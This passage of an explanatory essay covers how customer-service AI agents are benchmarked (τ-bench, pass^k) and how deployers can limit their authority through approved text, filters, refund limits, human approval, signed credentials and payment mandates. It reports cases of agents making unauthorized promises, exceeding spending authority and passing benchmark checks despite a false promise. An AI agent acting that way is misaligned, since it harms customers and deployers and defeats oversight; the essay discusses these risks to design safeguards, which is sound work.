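The original τ-bench had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, each written to have a single correct outcome, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). According to *CAST* (2026), the shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 7 of the agent's 15 tools can change records. A successor, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also act, for example by changing a setting during a technical support call. *SEATauBench* (2026) notes that τ³-bench has since added banking and voice calls, and that researchers have corrected the airline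 and shop tasks. Scores on the old and new versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that, on the airline and shop tasks, τ²-bench checks whether the final records match the correct ones and whether the agent told the customer everything necessary. These checks work better for an AI agent that issues refunds than for a chatbot that only talks. If an agent made an error like that of Air Canada's chatbot and promised a passenger a refund without issuing it, the records would stay correct. The agent could then pass both checks, even though the airline might have to honor the promise.

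A failed task is not always a breach of policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists several ways to fail, including giving wrong information, violating a policy, not completing a transaction and misunderstanding the customer. Wrongly refusing a refund counts as a failure, as does wrongly granting one, so a failure rate of 10% does not mean that the agent exceeds its authority in 10% of conversations.

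Another limitation is that the customers are simulated. A language model following a script tends to state its request clearly and has no money at stake, whereas real customers make typing errors, change their minds, mention irrelevant grievances and sometimes lie. One variant, τ-trait, partly addresses this by varying the customer's personality over 218 tasks, but it still uses simulated customers.

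### Why one success is not enough

Most published scores give the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) proposed a stricter measure for customer service, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. The customer's situation stays the same and only the wording of the conversation varies, so an agent that follows the policy should succeed every time.

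To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from c. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task and k is 4, then 70 of the 210 possible groups of four attempts contain only successes. The estimate for that task is therefore one third, although the agent succeeded 80% of the time.

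The older measure pass@k, common in tests of computer programming, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and a 6% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4). Pass@k makes sense when a programmer can run every version and keep one that works. It is the wrong measure for a customer asking a chatbot about a refund, because she cannot test several answers to find the right one.

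The next table shows how quickly success falls if an agent has the same chance of success on every task and each attempt is independent:

| Success in one attempt | All 4 attempts succeed | All 8 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98% | 96% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |

An agent with a score of 90% would thus fail at least once in eight attempts on more than half of the tasks. Another agent could have the same average but always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, so its pass^8 would also be 90%. *SEATauBench* measures this difference by dividing the repeated-attempt score by the single-attempt score, which gives 0.48 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

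Both agents fail one customer in ten, so their errors may cost the company the same amount. But the second agent's errors are much easier to find and fix, because a tester who asks each question once will see all of them. The first agent will answer most of the tester's questions correctly, then give some customers wrong answers to the same questions.

When τ-bench appeared in 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Its chance of completing the same retail task in all eight attempts was below 25%. Models have improved greatly since then, but a single run can still hide inconsistent answers.

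Some models are much more consistent than others. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports tests of two OpenAI models on 25 engineering problems, with three runs each. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run, but GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in every run. The margins of error on their first-run scores overlapped, so a company that compared the two on one run might have bought the cheaper Sol without noticing the difference. The buyer of a customer service chatbot faces the same risk, although customer complaints differ from engineering problems.

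Testing whether a chatbot keeps to its instructions therefore involves asking the same question many times. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong answer to a particular refund question one time in 20. A shop that asks the question once has a 95% chance of missing the error. It would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, and about 600 times if the chatbot were wrong one time in 200. Asking 500 questions 59 times each takes 29,500 conversations, which is impractical for human testers but feasible for software that plays the customer. The shop would have to repeat the tests whenever its supplier changed the model.

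## How much authority should a deployed AI agent hold?

Testing helps a deployer estimate how often its AI agent goes wrong, but the deployer still has to decide what the agent may do. If a shop secretly instructs its chatbot never to promise refunds above CAD 50, the law may still require the shop to honor a larger refund that the chatbot promises. A limit helps the company if it prevents the agent from making a larger commitment, or if the customer can see it before relying on the promise.

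Employers face a similar problem with staff. Kolt quotes Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, who observed that people entrusted with others' affairs can use their power for more purposes than they are allowed to. Employers manage this risk with training, supervision and the threat of dismissal. The deployer of an AI agent can often remove it by taking away the agent's ability to act beyond its authority.

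### Answers about policy

The Air Canada and Cursor disputes both began with a wrong answer about a rule. The strictest way to prevent such answers is to have the model choose from passages that employees have approved, and have an ordinary program display the chosen one word for word. The customer then reads the company's real policy, and if that passage becomes a term of her contract, it is one the company meant to offer.

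A model that writes its own answer from the approved documents can still change "30 days from delivery" to "30 days from purchase". Showing customers the passage itself prevents that error, but the model may still pick the wrong passage. For example, it might show a passenger flying to Lisbon the refund rule for domestic flights, which is accurate but misleads her. The program can make this less likely by stating which tickets the passage covers, or by taking her refund deadline from the reservation system.

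The approved text also has to be accurate. A company that displays an outdated passage would struggle to argue that the statement was unexpected, because its own staff put it there.

### Keeping the conversation separate from the deal

A company can let its chatbot discuss a purchase freely but make the actual offer elsewhere. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe such a design for payments. They work for ChainIT, which sells the system, so their paper is better evidence of the design than of its effectiveness. The model may gather information and propose a transaction, but the credential it holds during the session cannot release any money. A separate program with fixed rules decides whether to issue another credential, which is valid only once and for one exact transaction.

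This stops unauthorized payments, but it doesn't prevent unauthorized promises, because customers never see credentials. The separation also has to be visible in the conversation. Suppose Quinn had told Giacomelli that it would pass his details to a buyer, who would email him a written offer that afternoon. No reasonable person would have taken that message for an offer. It would also have been more effective than a general notice in a footer, because it would have told him what would happen next.

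The protection disappears if the chatbot then names a price and a time to "lock in" the deal. The company therefore needs a filter, an ordinary program that holds back any message containing a price the pricing system did not supply. A filter can miss an offer such as "half off", which contains no number, but Aesthetify needed little more than a filter to stop its chatbot from inventing specialist titles.

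### Limits outside the model

Limiting the amount a shop's refund program can pay does not stop the shop's chatbot from promising more, so the shop should have the program display the decision on each refund. The chatbot may write that it will request CAD 400. The program then displays either "Refund approved" or "An employee must approve this request". A customer who sees the second message cannot reasonably believe that the refund has already been approved.

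A customer can easily get around a limit on each refund by asking for CAD 50 eight times instead of CAD 400 once, so the program has to count earlier refunds on the same order. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that tracks a session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

Blackburn and colleagues point out that simultaneous requests cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a shop allows its chatbot CAD 1,000 of refunds a day and CAD 400 remains. Two conversations check the balance at the same moment and each approves CAD 300. The shop has exceeded its budget by CAD 200, and it has no argument against either customer, because neither knew that the budget existed. The program can prevent this by reserving the money before it approves a refund.

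Generous limits can also count against a company, because its settings are evidence of the agent's actual authority. If a shop leaves the refund limit at its supplier's default of CAD 500, it has arguably authorized refunds up to that amount, even if nobody at the shop chose the figure. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that implied authority may also arise where a user has repeatedly let an agent perform a type of task without intervening.

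### Confirmation before a contract forms

A confirmation page shows the customer the item, price and main terms and asks her to approve them before she is bound. American companies have an extra reason to include one. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual can sometimes undo a transaction if the company's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct an error, even her own, such as ordering 11 kettles instead of one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that a company cannot remove this right in its terms.

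The page also protects the company from its chatbot's errors if it takes the price from the company's catalog, because it then corrects a misquoted price before the customer pays. If it copies the price from the conversation instead, it makes the company's position worse, because the customer can now point to a second message with the same price and a button underneath it.

Customers may not notice a corrected price, particularly if the difference is small, so the page should point it out, for example by stating that the assistant quoted CAD 70 but the price is CAD 80. Otherwise, a customer who pays without noticing the change could still complain that the chatbot misled her into buying.

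### Human approval above a threshold

A company can let its AI agent make small commitments and send larger ones to an employee for approval. Once the employee approves one, the company has few grounds to dispute it, because a person with authority has read the terms and agreed to them. The approval should apply only to the transaction the employee saw. Blackburn and colleagues achieve this with a digest, a short code calculated from the recipient, the amount and other details. If any of these details changes, the code changes too and the approval is no longer valid. Without such a check, an employee might approve a refund of CAD 400 and the agent might then send CAD 4,000.

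A company can set the threshold for having employees check an AI agent's commitments by comparing the cost of checking with the loss from errors. Suppose 0.5% of the commitments are wrong and each check costs 5, in any currency. Checking 200 commitments costs 1,000 and finds one error on average, so checking pays if the average loss from a wrong commitment is more than 1,000.

This figure is the company's loss, which may be quite different from the size of the commitment. A refund of 1,000 costs the company 1,000 if it owed the customer nothing, but only 100 if it already owed 900. If wrong commitments typically cost a fifth of their value, a commitment of 5,000 would cost 1,000, so employees should check those above 5,000.

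The calculation also assumes that the check catches every error and that errors are no likelier in large deals. The break-even point moves considerably if either assumption fails:

| Assumption | Calculation | Checking pays if the average loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% wrong, every error caught | 5 ÷ 0.005 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% wrong, 80% of errors caught | 5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) | 1,250 |
| 0.5% wrong, half of errors caught | 5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.5) | 2,000 |
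| 2% of large commitments wrong, every error caught | 5 ÷ 0.02 | 250 |
| 2% of large commitments wrong, half of errors caught | 5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) | 500 |

Both assumptions are doubtful. An employee who has found nothing wrong with the last 199 commitments may not read the next one very carefully. Errors are also probably more common among large commitments, partly because people who manipulate chatbots tend to want large sums and because an error can itself make a commitment large. Suppose 50 of 10,000 refunds are wrong, including 10 of the 30 refunds above 1,000. The overall error rate is 0.5%, but a third of the refunds above 1,000 are wrong. Checking those 30 refunds would cost 150. If the company owed nothing on the 10 wrong ones, the checks would save it more than 10,000. Companies should therefore estimate error rates separately for small and large commitments.

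Another AI model could do some of the checking. If an automated check costs 0.05 and catches only a fifth of the errors, it pays when the average loss from an error exceeds 50. The remaining error rate would be 0.4%, which would raise the break-even point for a human check to 1,250. But a fifth may be optimistic if the two models share weaknesses, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did in Project Vend.

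Courts may eventually examine how much authority a company gave its AI agent. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks a plaintiff could argue that an agent is defectively designed if it can take high-stakes actions without human approval. The firm also expects the standard of reasonable care to change quickly, so a level of autonomy that seems acceptable today may later look negligent. A written threshold calculation would help a company show that it had considered the risk, provided it counted its customers' losses as well as its own. AI suppliers may require human oversight in their contracts. A deployer that ignored such a term might lose its claim against the supplier, but the term would not affect what it owed the customer.

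### Records and corrections

Along with the transcript of the conversation, the company should keep the version of the policy that applied that day, the limits in force, what the confirmation page displayed and the name of any employee who approved the deal. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends logs that capture what an AI agent did, when and why. The reasons in such a log are the least reliable part. Kolt regards it as an open scientific question whether AI agents accurately communicate what they "know".

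Emailing the customer a transcript gives her the same evidence the company has and makes it harder for either side to misremember what the chatbot promised.

Records also help a company find and correct errors before a customer accepts a mistaken offer or relies on a false statement.

Businesses can agree to allow corrections even after a contract has formed. In one version of the draft terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, a business that does not promptly object to an unexpected outcome remains bound by it. In another, if a business objects promptly, both sides review what the system did and decide whether to release the one that objected. The draft does not define "promptly", so a wholesaler whose AI agent gives away stock on Friday night may object too late if nobody reads the log until Monday. Companies also have reason to check sooner because the British regulator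 expects them to review their AI agents' exchanges regularly.

### Showing authority to a customer's AI agent

A visible limit on an AI agent's authority is useful only if somebody reads it. When a customer sends her own AI agent to deal with a shop, a person may never read the notice beside the chat window. Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unsettled whether a consumer has received notice of a company's terms, or agreed to them, if only her AI agent encountered them. Limits that software can read and check would avoid part of this problem.

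*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls current methods of limiting AI agents one-sided, because a deployer can give its agent instructions or block some of its actions, but the other party never learns about these restrictions. The paper proposes a signed digital credential that would let the other party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. The credential would extend existing sign-in systems, such as those that let an app read someone's calendar.

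South and colleagues mainly discuss credentials for agents that work for individual users, but a shop could issue a similar credential to its chatbot. It might allow discounts of up to 10% on listed goods until 31 December. They expect credentials to reduce the need for apparent authority. In this example, the shop could hardly disown an 8% discount, because it had signed a credential permitting that discount. A customer whose software had read the credential could not reasonably believe that the chatbot was allowed to give 30%.

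A credential establishes what an AI agent may do but does not make its statements true. A chatbot with valid authority to explain refund rules can still explain them wrongly, and its deployer would then be in much the same position as Air Canada.

Credentials could also settle disputes over whether a customer could still rely on authority that the company had withdrawn. Blackburn and colleagues describe a system that checks at each transaction whether a grant of authority is still valid. If a customer's software could easily make that check but did not, her belief that the agent still had that authority would look less reasonable.

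*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes tokens that keep the original permissions from expanding when one AI agent delegates work to another. However, the survey notes that a model may select those permissions, and if it selects the wrong ones, the token would reliably enforce the wrong limit. South and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own proposal. A model would translate a person's plain-language instructions into formal rules, and the person might miss a mistake when reviewing them. They also warn that repeated sign-ins would be inconvenient and that sign-in providers could track what people's agents do.

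Businesses that trade with each other regularly can put the same information in a contract, using the lists of eligible systems and agreed parameters in the draft terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner. The technical specifications for eligible systems could require each system to carry a signed credential.

### Signed payment mandates

Consumers rarely negotiate such contracts, but payment systems may give them something comparable. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, is a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Suppose a shopper wants a color laser printer for no more than SGD 300. If she will not be present to approve the final purchase, the process in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* runs roughly as follows:

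1. A trusted screen that does not use a language model shows her the limits, and she signs them. The result is an "open" mandate.
2. The shop sends her AI agent a signed checkout that states the item and the price.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate, which a code ties to that exact checkout.
4. Programs at the shop and the payment companies check the closed mandate against her limits before the payment goes through.

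If the buyer is present, she sees the final checkout and signs for it herself. Whether or not she is present, the checks must run in ordinary, predictable code, even if the shop also uses a language model. AP2 treats signed proof of what people intended as a better basis for trust than an interpretation of a model's output.

A signed mandate is strong evidence of what the shopper permitted, but it doesn't show that the shop's price was right, and AP2 leaves it to others to decide how to resolve disputes. If the shop's chatbot misprices the printer at SGD 66 and that price reaches the checkout, the price is well under the shopper's limit, every signature is valid and the payment succeeds. The shop has also signed for the price, and AP2 makes merchants responsible for their own prices and discounts. A court would still have to apply the law of mistake, although no person on the customer's side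 saw the price before the sale. The shop can avoid the dispute by taking the checkout price from its catalog.

Payment mandates may spread without new legislation. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's working group on payments. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026.

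### When the customer's agent makes the mistake

The shopper's agent can also exceed its authority. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for USD 31.43, including taxes and fees. If the grocer saw only an ordinary order at its normal price, it had no reason to suspect a problem, and the customer would probably have to pay.

The American rule on correcting errors may not help the egg buyer. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as allowing people to undo purchases by AI agents if they had no opportunity to correct a mistake. South and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as relief for an individual who makes an error while interacting with an electronic agent. The narrower reading better fits the Act, which refers to an individual's error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. The egg buyer made no such error, because the mistake was her own agent's.

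The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for legislators, adopted model rules in April 2025 that might better protect consumers who use "digital assistants" to make or perform contracts. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits when an assistant's actions count as the consumer's if those actions depart from reasonable expectations.

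At that webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether the rules were fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. The grocer, for example, could not know what the customer considered a reasonable price for eggs. A signed mandate would largely address this concern. If the customer had set a limit of USD 10 and the grocer's software could read it, the grocer would have little cause to complain about losing a sale at USD 31.43. Without a limit, it seems fairer for the customer or the supplier of her assistant to bear the loss.

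European legislators may take up these questions soon. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Among many other subjects, the proposal covers AI agents acting on people's behalf (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). As of 12 November, neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

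A shop may also be able to keep customers' AI agents out. On 9 March 2026, a US federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet agent logged in to users' Amazon accounts at their request and bought things for them. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the court thought Amazon was likely to succeed because Comet had its users' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. Unless the appeal succeeds, a customer's mandate may prove she authorized a purchase without giving her agent the right to use the shop's website.

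### What narrow authority costs

A chatbot that cannot promise anything is safe for the company but not much use to its customers. A passenger whose airline cancels her flight at midnight wants another seat, and a chatbot that can only quote the airline's policy cannot give her one. If every request has to wait for an employee, the company is paying for both the chatbot and the employee. Kolt notes a similar problem with human agents, whose requests for clarification take up the principal's time and can undermine the value of delegating.

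Delay also raises the threshold. Suppose one customer in 50 gives up while waiting for approval, and each lost sale would have earned the company a profit of 100. Waiting then adds an average of 2 to the cost of each check, and the break-even loss rises from 1,000 to 1,400. More customers would probably give up on a hotel room for tonight than on a sofa.

Approved text may not quite answer an unusual question. The company could let the model explain the rule in its own words and have a program display the official passage underneath. Unlike a link to another page, this would let the customer see any contradiction and ask about it. The company should state clearly that the official passage prevails, so that customers don't have to guess which statement to believe.

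The case for broad authority is strongest where commitments are small, frequent and easy to reverse. Suppose an AI agent issues 2,000 refunds of less than CAD 50 each, and 0.5% are wrong, with an average loss of CAD 20. The ten errors cost the company CAD 200, while checking every refund would cost CAD 10,000. The company should let the agent issue these refunds and honor its mistakes, which also avoids disputes about the agent's authority. The case is weaker for buying a customer's car or forgiving a loan of CAD 40,000, because the company makes few such commitments and one error could cost more than years of checks.

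Between these extremes, a company can extend an agent's authority gradually. A shop that wants to raise its refund limit from 50 to 100 could first have employees check every refund in that range for a few months. A good record on refunds below 50 would not be enough, because customers have more to gain from misleading the agent as the limit rises.
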